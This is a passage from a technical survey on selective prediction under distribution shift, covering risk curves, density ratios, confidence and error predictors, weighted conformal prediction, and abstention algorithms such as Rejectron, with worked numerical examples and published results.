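The risk curve plots the error rate among a model's answers against the fraction of inputs it answers. If the model in the three-region example answers inputs in order of rising w(x), it starts with region A, where its error rate is 5 percent. Adding region B raises the answered fraction to 50 percent and the error rate to (1 + 3) / 50 = 8 percent, so accuracy is 92 percent on the answered half, compared with 81 percent on all inputs. The drawback, as before, is that 70 percent of the declined predictions are right.

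For detecting errors, the AUC (or AUROC) is the probability that a random wrong prediction is scored as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, with ties counting half. Region A contains 1/19 of the wrong predictions and 19/81 of the correct ones, region B contains 3/19 and 27/81, and region C contains 15/19 and 35/81. The wrong prediction has the higher ratio in 48.5 percent of pairs and the same ratio in 40.6 percent, so the AUC is 0.69. With the flatter accuracies of 83, 82 and 80 percent, the AUC would be only 0.52.

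Another measure is the area under the risk curve, which is the average error over all answered fractions. It is 10.5 percent in the example, compared with 19 percent for a random order and 1.9 percent for an order that puts every correct prediction before every wrong one. The normalised area rescales this so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1, which gives 0.50 in the example.

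### The best possible score

Suppose a model answers an input it has a 70 percent chance of getting right and declines an equally common one it has a 90 percent chance of getting right. Swapping the two would lower the error without changing the fraction of inputs answered. If the model ranks inputs by the probability of a correct prediction, 1 − r(x), and answers the highest-ranked ones, no swap can lower the error, so no other score can do better.

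We can also write this score as a ratio of densities. Let a be the model's accuracy on the target, p_c(x) the density of the target inputs it predicts correctly, and p_w(x) the density of those it predicts wrongly. Then t(x)[1 − r(x)] = a p_c(x), because both sides describe the correct predictions at x. Similarly, t(x) r(x) = (1 − a) p_w(x). Dividing one equation by the other gives

[1 − r(x)] / r(x) = [a / (1 − a)] × [p_c(x) / p_w(x)].

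The left side is the odds that the prediction is right, and a / (1 − a) is the same for every input, so ranking by p_c(x) / p_w(x) is the same as ranking by the probability of being right. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives this result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem on the best way to decide between two hypotheses. In the three regions, p_c(x) / p_w(x) is 4.5, 2.1 and 0.55. Multiplying by a / (1 − a) = 81/19 gives odds of 19, 9 and 2.3, which match accuracies of 95, 90 and 70 percent.

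The density ratio w(x) instead compares the target with the source. It ranks predictions by their probability of being wrong only if inputs with equal w(x) are equally likely to be predicted correctly, and that likelihood falls as w(x) rises. Both conditions hold in the original example, so no score could exceed the AUC of 0.69 that w(x) reaches there. If the accuracies of A and C were swapped, the AUC of w(x) would be 0.28, worse than chance. If the model were wrong about every foggy photograph in region C and right about every clear one, w(x) would still have an AUC of 0.69, but the best possible score would reach 0.95.

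### Learning from past mistakes

Heng and Soh divide labelled training examples into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, then use the two groups to estimate the correct-to-wrong ratio. One of their scores compares a new input's average log distance, in the model's feature space, to the nearest 25 to 50 examples in each group. The score is high when the input is close to examples the model gets right and far from those it gets wrong. A group's density is high where its members are close together, so the difference between the two averages approximates the logarithm of the density ratio, up to scale and a constant.

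These examples come from the source, but under covariate shift that doesn't change the ranking, because the error rate r(x) is the same in both distributions and only the constant a / (1 − a) differs. In the three-region example, the source ratios are 1.9, 0.89 and 0.23, which are the target ratios divided by 2.4. The estimate is still unreliable where the source has few examples.

Heng and Soh tested the scores on three image classifiers and a classifier of Amazon reviews. CLIP matches images with written descriptions, EVA is a large network trained with labels, and ResNet-50 is an older, smaller one. The table gives the normalised area under the risk curve, so lower is better. Each image result is an average over four test sets: ordinary ImageNet photographs alone, and those photographs mixed with sketches, with digitally corrupted photographs, or with ImageNet-V2. "Margin" is the gap between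 the classifier's two highest outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| Margin | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.410 |
| Distance to training examples | 0.567 | 0.282 | 0.940 | 0.711 |
| Right-versus-wrong distance | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 | 0.412 |
| Right-versus-wrong distance and margin | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 | 0.394 |

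Plain distance to the training examples measures only how unfamiliar an input is, and it ranked ResNet-50's predictions barely better than a random order. Using the model's past mistakes improved the ranking on all four classifiers. But the margin alone, which needs no labelled examples, did about as well or better, and combining the two clearly helped only on CLIP. On the mixture with sketches, ResNet-50's ordinary confidence beat the combination (0.196 against 0.221, where lower is better).

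The combined score needs few labels to improve on CLIP's margin alone. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the margin scored 0.246 (lower is better), while the combination scored 0.229 with 1 percent of the labelled examples and 0.187 with all of them. With 0.1 percent, the combination was no better than the margin.

### Confidence and trained error predictors

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using a model's highest class probability, its confidence, as a baseline for detecting errors. If confidence equals the true probability of being right at every input, no other score can rank the predictions better, including one that adds a density ratio. But on unfamiliar inputs, the same confidence often corresponds to a different probability of being right.

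Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a language model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other datasets, such as one with questions about news articles. When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right about 80 percent of the time on SQuAD but only 45 percent of the time on the other datasets. A single confidence threshold therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions.

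As a remedy, they trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether the first model's answer is right. This error predictor uses seven features: the passage length, the answer length and the first model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on labelled SQuAD questions and a third dataset that wasn't in the test. The table shows what share of the questions each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 choices of test dataset and third dataset.

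| Score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The error predictor's advantage almost disappeared when the test questions came only from SQuAD or only from the other dataset, so most of its gain came from comparing familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, where confidence is misleading. The error predictor also depended heavily on confidence, and without the five probabilities it could answer only 24.6 percent of the questions at 80 percent accuracy.

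Distribution shift can also make an error predictor less accurate. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two language models to write programs and then judge whether each program was correct. Tests showed whether each program worked and whether the model's verdict was right. The researchers tried to predict both results without running the program.

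Confidence here is the probability the model gives to its answer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and is trained on programs with known test results. The localised probe uses only six directions in that state, chosen because changing them changes the model's verdict. Campos and colleagues trained each probe on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java), then tested it on new problems in the same language or in one of the other two. The table gives the AUCs.

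| Model and what is predicted | Confidence, same language | Confidence, new language | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Localised probe, same language | Localised probe, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program works | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, program works | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict is right | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
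| gpt-oss, verdict is right | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Confidence performed about as well when the language changed, though for gpt-oss's verdicts it was already close to chance. In predicting whether programs work, the ordinary probe's lead over confidence shrank from 0.12 to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.16 to almost nothing for gpt-oss. The localised probe held up well on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, where it beat the best of the other non-causal methods by 0.04 on average, but it had no such advantage for gpt-oss.

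Predicting verdicts was harder still when the benchmark changed. Campos and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-Coder on programming-contest problems and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. The probes' AUCs fell below 0.5, while confidence had an AUC of 0.55.

These AUCs also overstate how well the methods predict whether a single program works, because they come from comparing programs written for different problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder in the same language, a probe applied to the problem before the model had written any code had an AUC of 0.891, about the same as one applied to the finished program (0.886). The probes mostly detect hard problems, much as w(x) can identify region C without showing which predictions there are wrong.

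### What a density ratio adds to confidence

A density ratio can improve on confidence only by separating inputs that have equal confidence but different chances of being right. For example, if a ratio could pick out the SQuAD questions among those answered with a confidence of 0.6, the model could answer them with 80 percent accuracy and decline the rest.

No published study seems to compare confidence with a density ratio estimated from the actual target, but some come close. Kamath and colleagues trained a domain classifier to recognise SQuAD questions, using the same seven features and training questions as for the error predictor. Ranking by the classifier's output gives the same order as ranking by an estimated density ratio. At 80 percent accuracy, this ranking allowed 37.9 percent of the questions to be answered, compared with 48.2 percent for confidence and 56.1 percent for the error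 predictor.

This ratio compares SQuAD with the third dataset, not with the one in the test, so a ratio for the real target might do better. But the model is right on only 81 percent of SQuAD questions and 18 to 48 percent of those from the other datasets, so even a perfect detector that put all the SQuAD questions first, in random order, could not reach 90 percent accuracy. At 80 percent accuracy, it would let the model answer about 51 percent of the questions, slightly more than ranking by confidence would but fewer than the error predictor would.

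Information about where a question comes from may still help predict errors when combined with the model's confidence. Removing passage length from the error predictor lowered the share of questions the model could answer at 80 percent accuracy from 56.1 to 51.7 percent. Passage length differs a lot between the datasets, so it indicates which one a question came from. But longer passages also contain more possible wrong answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a question's origin.

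Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, combined confidence with a density ratio. They fitted one bell curve to the features of the training inputs and another to those of general web text. The difference between an input's squared distances to the two curves is the logarithm of a density ratio, up to scale and a constant, with web text standing in for the target. They then added the percentile ranks of this ratio and the model's confidence in its output.

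One model learned to summarise news by training on BBC articles. People rated its summaries of 100 texts from each of four collections: BBC articles, other news, informal stories and dialogues. Another model translated English into French, and an automatic measure rated the quality of its translations. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the outputs agrees with their ranking by quality. Each number is the share of pairs of outputs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, apart from ties.

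| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all collections | Translations, familiar kind only | Translations, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Density ratio of the input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Both | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Among the BBC articles, the ratio was almost useless, and adding it to confidence made the ranking worse. Across all four collections, the ratio was slightly better than confidence, and combining them was better than using either alone. For translations, the ratio was weaker than confidence in both settings, but adding it to confidence still improved the ranking when the texts were mixed. These results are the best evidence here for using a density ratio to find poor outputs, and they suggest that much of the ratio's value comes from distinguishing between collections.

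Ren and colleagues also found that detecting unfamiliar texts well isn't enough for deciding when the model should answer. A domain classifier distinguished CNN and Daily Mail news from BBC articles with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the bell-curve ratio. But the classifier gave unfamiliar news and dialogues similar scores, while the bell-curve ratio placed the news between familiar texts and dialogues. They considered the bell-curve ratio more suitable for this decision.

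For images, the gains from adding novelty to confidence are smaller. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested three networks on 77 shifted sets of images. Confidence detected errors with average AUCs of 0.854, 0.853 and 0.832. Novelty, measured as distance to the nearest training examples in the network's features, gave 0.494, 0.525 and 0.684, so on its own it was no better than chance on the first network and little better on the second.

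Shin and Kim explain why combining distance with confidence usually adds so little. Training a classifier spreads the classes apart in its features, so distance mostly measures how clearly an image belongs to a class, which confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, removes the directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines this with confidence. It raised the average AUCs by 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, with the largest gain where confidence was weakest. Across 385 combinations of five networks and various shifts, its AUC was lower than that of confidence in only six, by at most 0.0002.

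Combining scores less carefully can make the ranking worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier and added a simple feature distance to two measures of its confidence, and the AUC for detecting errors fell from 0.924 to 0.881. The formula for combining the scores was fitted on 1,000 images with just 76 errors, and it was fitted to predict error probabilities rather than to rank the predictions. This was a single training run with no distribution shift, so it is weak evidence about how useful distance would be on unfamiliar images.

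## Abstention rules and prediction sets with guarantees

Density ratios that are too coarse to show which individual predictions to trust can still help a user guard against errors. The user can replace the predicted label with a prediction set, which contains the true label with a chosen probability (the coverage), or let the model abstain on some inputs. Unlike the flagging rule, both methods have proven guarantees, but these apply to averages over many inputs.

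### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds prediction sets from any trained model. It needs calibration examples, which are labelled source examples that played no part in training. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted it to a shifted target by weighting these examples with density ratios. The most common version has four steps:

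1. Give each calibration example a score that is high when its true label fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the true label.
2. Weight each score by the example's density ratio. Add one more score, infinity, weighted by the ratio of the new input. Divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards until they reach the required coverage. The score at that point is the threshold, a weighted quantile.
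4. Include every label whose score for the new input is at or below the threshold.

The infinite score stands in for the score of the new input's true label. Nobody knows that score, so the method assumes the worst.

Suppose there are 20 calibration examples, 12 from region A, 6 from region B and 2 from region C. Their ratios add up to 4 for region A, 6 for B and 10 for C, or 20 in total. The highest score is 0.95, for an example from region C, and the second highest is 0.70, for one from region B. The model gives a new photograph a 75 percent chance of showing a bus, 20 percent a truck, 4 percent a car and 1 percent a tram, so the labels' scores are 0.25, 0.80, 0.96 and 0.99. The required coverage is 90 percent.

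| Ratio of the new input | Its share of the weight | Share of the 20 calibration scores | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.95 | bus, truck |
| 1 | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.95 | bus, truck |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | infinite | all four labels |

With a ratio of 1, the 19 scores up to 0.70 hold only 15/21 of the weight, or 71 percent, so the threshold is 0.95. With equal weights, they would hold 19/21, or 90.5 percent, and the set would contain only "bus". With a ratio of 5, all the calibration scores together hold only 80 percent of the weight, which is less than the required 90 percent, so the method can't exclude any label.

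To see why this gives the right coverage, suppose someone shuffles the 20 calibration examples and the new one. Without a shift, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift, each one's probability is proportional to its density ratio. The true label's score is therefore at or below the weighted 90 percent quantile at least 90 percent of the time. The proof requires that the link between inputs and labels is unchanged, that the source covers the target, and that the ratios are exact up to a common factor, which cancels when step 2 divides by their sum. It doesn't require an accurate model. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same strategy for label shift.

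### The set of all labels as a flag

At 90 percent coverage, an input gets every label if its density ratio exceeds a ninth of the sum of the calibration ratios, which is about 2.2 in the example. This cut-off is more principled than one picked by hand because it follows from the required coverage and the amount of calibration data. With 200 calibration examples in the same proportions, the cut-off would be 22. An input from region C would then hold only 2.4 percent of the weight, and 20 calibration examples from that region would help set its threshold.

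The flag means the calibration data contain too little evidence about such inputs, not that the prediction is probably wrong. With 20 calibration examples, the method would return every label in region C even if the model were 98 percent accurate there.

Coverage of 90 percent is an average over the target. With a large calibration sample, the sets might contain the true label for every input in regions A and B but only 80 percent of those in region C, because the three regions would then contribute 20, 30 and 40 points to the total. Within region C, the sets might cover every clear photograph but only a third of the foggy ones. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that this limitation is unavoidable. A method that guarantees the coverage at practically every input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length wherever single inputs have zero probability.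 Tibshirani and colleagues can guarantee average coverage near one input chosen in advance by giving nearby calibration examples more weight, but each new choice requires a new calculation.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. Each of 5,000 random splits involved fitting a linear regression, computing intervals for the noise level, and creating a shift by favouring low frequencies and high values of another variable. Ordinary 90 percent intervals covered 90.2 percent of unshifted test points but only 82.2 percent of shifted ones. Weighting with the true density ratios raised coverage of the shifted points to 90.8 percent, and weighting with ratios estimated by a domain classifier raised it to 91.0 percent. Coverage varied more from split to split with weights,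 by about as much as would be expected from the smaller effective sample size.

Estimating the ratio was easy in this case because there were few variables and logistic regression had exactly the right form. Tibshirani and colleagues also tried random forests as the domain classifier. These sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which made the ratio infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the resulting intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

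### What errors in the ratios do to coverage

Lei and Candès proved in 2021 that errors in the estimated ratios lower average coverage by at most half the average size of those errors over the source. Suppose an estimator gives the three regions ratios of 0.5, 1 and 4 when the true ratios are 1/3, 1 and 5. The average error is 0.2, so average coverage could fall from 90 percent to as low as 80 percent.

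The actual loss of coverage is often smaller. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that only the part of the ratio error that is related to the scores affects coverage. Suppose the mistaken ratios describe a target with 30 percent of its inputs in region A, 30 in B and 40 in C, while the true shares are 20, 30 and 50 percent. If the sets cover everything in A and B, the method will set coverage in C to 75 percent, since 30 + 30 + 0.4 × 75 = 90. True coverage is then 20 + 30 + 0.5 × 75 = 87.5 percent. If the scores had the same distribution in every region, the mistake would not reduce coverage.

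The guarantee also averages over calibration samples, but a user has only one. Even without a shift, about half of all large calibration samples give sets that cover slightly less than required. Density ratios increase this variation. With 1,000 calibration examples, Pournaderi's formula gives coverage a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points when there is no shift, and 2.1 points in the three-region example if all the missed labels are in region C.

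Errors in the ratios that are unrelated to the scores can therefore do harm even when they barely change average coverage. Suppose nothing has shifted, but an estimator gives a random 5 percent of inputs a ratio of 10 and the rest a ratio of about 0.53. Average coverage stays close to 90 percent, but the same formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a user is much more likely than with correct ratios to get a set with 87 percent coverage.

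A stronger guarantee limits the probability of drawing a calibration sample that leads to too little coverage, but it requires aiming for higher coverage than needed. For 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, when no density ratio exceeds 4, Pournaderi's simplest bound requires 9,600 calibration examples before this higher target drops below 100 percent. A sharper bound requires 1,100.

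Rare groups are less of a problem than you would expect from their ratios. If a group makes up 0.05 percent of the source and about 1 percent of the target, its ratio is 21, and a bound based on the largest ratio is as loose as if the calibration sample were 21 times smaller. At 95 percent coverage, Pournaderi's best bound depends mainly on the average ratio among the 5 percent of target inputs with the highest ratios, which is 5.2 in this example.

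*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gets the stronger guarantee by discarding calibration examples at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest ratio. In the three-region example, this keeps about 200 of 1,000 calibration examples: 40 from region A, 60 from B and all 100 from C, which match the target's proportions. Ordinary methods then apply to the examples that remain. When the ratios are uncertain, the method takes an interval for each one and builds sets that allow for the worst combination. It kept the error within its limit on nine shifts in image collections, while earlier methods, including weighted conformal prediction, did not. However, because the discarding is random, two people with the same data can get different sets.

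### Capping the ratios

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) studies density ratios with no upper limit. In its example, a small share of the target distribution comes from a tiny region that the source rarely samples. The two distributions are almost the same overall, but the ratio in that region can be arbitrarily large, so a few calibration examples there can change the threshold greatly. The estimated ratio is also unreliable there because there are so few source samples.

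Their remedy is to cap the ratio during the least-squares fit. Capping it afterward, as Tibshirani and colleagues did with random forests, doesn't prevent the fit itself from being unstable. The cap makes the average ratio over the source less than 1, and it can reduce coverage by at most that shortfall. With a cap of 4.5 in the three-region example, the average ratio is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.95. The shortfall is 5 points, so the target coverage rises from 90 percent to 95, plus an allowance for sampling error. With a cap of 3, the shortfall would be 20 points and the target would be 110 percent, so every prediction set would have to include all labels.

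Wang and Goel prove that coverage is then at least the required level for most calibration samples, and not far above it, if the family of ratios they fit includes the true one. The amount of data required depends on the cap rather than on the size of the largest true ratios. They tested the method on wildlife photographs, using cameras at 20 locations as the source and 20 other locations as the target, and required 80 percent coverage. Over 30 trials, ordinary conformal prediction covered well below that. Both weighted methods averaged close to 80 percent, and the capped one varied least. With caps of 40 and 80, however, coverage was again much too low. Choosing the cap is difficult because ordinary cross-validation is unstable when the ratios can be large.

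### Weights from the model's scores

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) avoids estimating a density ratio over the inputs. The true label's score is unknown for an unlabelled target input, but the model gives a score for every possible label. If an input has two possible labels, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the true label's score must be one of these. Taking the lowest score for every target input gives one distribution, and taking the highest gives another. The unknown distribution of true scores lies between them.

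The method chooses weights for the calibration examples that minimise a bound on the coverage error, averaged over all coverage levels. It works with single numbers, so it avoids estimating densities in many dimensions. The bound also holds if the link between inputs and labels changes, but it can be loose because the lowest and highest scores may be far apart. Correia and Louizos also try a narrower pair of score distributions, one from labels drawn at random and one from labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The true distribution usually lies between these two, but this isn't guaranteed.

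### Language models

Prompts for language models have so many dimensions that weighted conformal prediction often returns every possible answer. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. They then use a domain classifier to estimate the density ratio from the embeddings. A new prompt's ratio can still be far higher than those of the calibration prompts, so they replace it with the largest calibration ratio.

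Suppose 100 calibration prompts have ratios that add up to 100, with a maximum of 5, and a new prompt has a ratio of 50. The new prompt would have a third of the total weight, and its prediction set would contain every answer. With the replacement, it has 5/105 of the weight, or 4.8 percent, and gets an ordinary set. The sets become more informative, but their size no longer flags unfamiliar prompts, because the most unfamiliar prompt now has the same threshold as the most familiar one.

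Lin and colleagues found that coverage on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, was more reliable than with ordinary conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. As with other learned features, the labels must have a stable relationship to the embeddings as well as to the prompts.

### Abstention under arbitrary shift

Weighted conformal prediction can't handle target inputs that never occur in the source. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the inputs to shift in any way, including a target chosen by an adversary. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and produces a classifier together with a rule for when to abstain. In what they call PQ learning, two statements must hold with high probability:

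1. The classifier answers wrongly on at most a small share ε of target inputs.
2. It abstains on at most a share ε of source inputs.

The second limit applies to abstention on the source because a target made up entirely of unfamiliar inputs might justify abstaining on all of them. It still limits the share of target inputs without an answer to at most ε plus the total variation distance, which is the total amount by which the target's shares exceed the source's (40 percentage points in the three-region example). A tighter limit applies where the ratio is low. If abstention on the source is at most 1 percent and no ratio exceeds 5, abstention on the target is at most 5 percent.

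Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, never estimates these ratios. It assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class, such as all thresholds or all linear classifiers, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier from the class that makes no errors on the source examples.
2. Find another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on every source example but disagrees with it on as many target inputs as possible.
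3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule disagrees on more than a share ε of the target inputs that still get an answer.

The critic that Rosenfeld and Garg used to bound a model's error is built on the same idea.

Suppose the true rule gives label 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Source inputs lie only between 0 and 0.4, where the label is 0, and between 0.6 and 1, where it is 1. The classifier puts its threshold at 0.5, and target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits the source, so Rejectron abstains in that range, where these thresholds disagree, and answers the other 90 percent of target inputs. Half of the target inputs lie above 1, where the density ratio is infinite. A ratio rule would flag them all, but Rejectron answers them because every threshold that fits the source gives them label 1.

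Rejectron works only if the true labelling rule is the same in the source and the target. It stops only when no rule that fits the source disagrees with the classifier on many of the answered target inputs. The true rule fits the source, so the classifier can't disagree with it on many of those inputs. If the rule changed, the new one might not fit the source labels, and Rejectron would then never check the classifier against it. In the example where fewer people in region B have jobs, Rejectron could give wrong answers instead of abstaining.

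The guarantees also need a lot of data. For thresholds, with 100,000 source examples and 100,000 target inputs, the theorem limits wrong answers to 6.3 percent and abstention on the source to 3.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Noisy labels weaken the guarantees any method can give. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 2 percent of both distributions, no method can guarantee that both rates are below 5 percent.

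Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. It abstained when a domain classifier was confident enough that an image came from the target, which is the same as flagging high density ratios. They trained the letter classifier on eight lowercase letters. In one test, half the target images were capitals. In another, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 nearly identical copies. With a suitable cut-off, the simplified version made few errors and rejected few source images in both tests. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain using only source data, did very well on the capitals but had an error rate of 76.8 percent on the attacker's target.

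This is good evidence for flagging high ratios when the unfamiliar inputs are easy to recognise and the model is bad at them. But a domain classifier doesn't have Rejectron's guarantee, and a simple one can miss a dense cluster of target inputs among the source inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstention may fall mostly on groups that are rare in the training data, and that it is often better to collect more data from those groups.

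### Pricing abstention and making it practical

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give abstention a fixed penalty instead of limiting it on the source. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain to minimize the penalty under the worst rule in the class that fits the source labels. It needs no density ratio, because it uses only the source examples, the target inputs and the class of rules.

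The density ratio appears in the guarantee. If an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the expected loss in the three-region example, for threshold classifiers and 100,000 examples, is at most 4.04 percent, which is 0.1 × 40 percent plus 0.04 percent for sampling. Because no ratio in the example exceeds 5, a tighter version of the bound limits the expected loss to 0.18 percent. Kalai and Kanade point out that their bounds are essentially as good as if they had known both distributions.

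Both algorithms must repeatedly find the rule that best fits an artificial set of labels, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) connects PQ learning to reliable learning, an older problem in which a classifier may abstain but must rarely be wrong. Reliable learning is hard even for linear classifiers.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives much faster algorithms for sources that follow a standard distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve. The algorithms search for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the target than on the source. Almost all target inputs with extreme values of this polynomial must be unfamiliar, so the algorithms remove them and repeat the search until no such polynomial is left. For linear classifiers,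 the running time does not grow exponentially with any power of the number of dimensions, unlike that of all earlier PQ algorithms.

Other algorithms accept or reject the whole target sample. Earlier ones could reject it because of a tiny shift, and Goel and colleagues developed versions that can accept samples with moderate shifts. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the bound on the error after acceptance. The standard bound could be three times the best achievable error even when nothing had shifted. The new bound drops a term for the best achievable source error, but it still includes the lowest combined error on the source and the target, which depends on the target labels.
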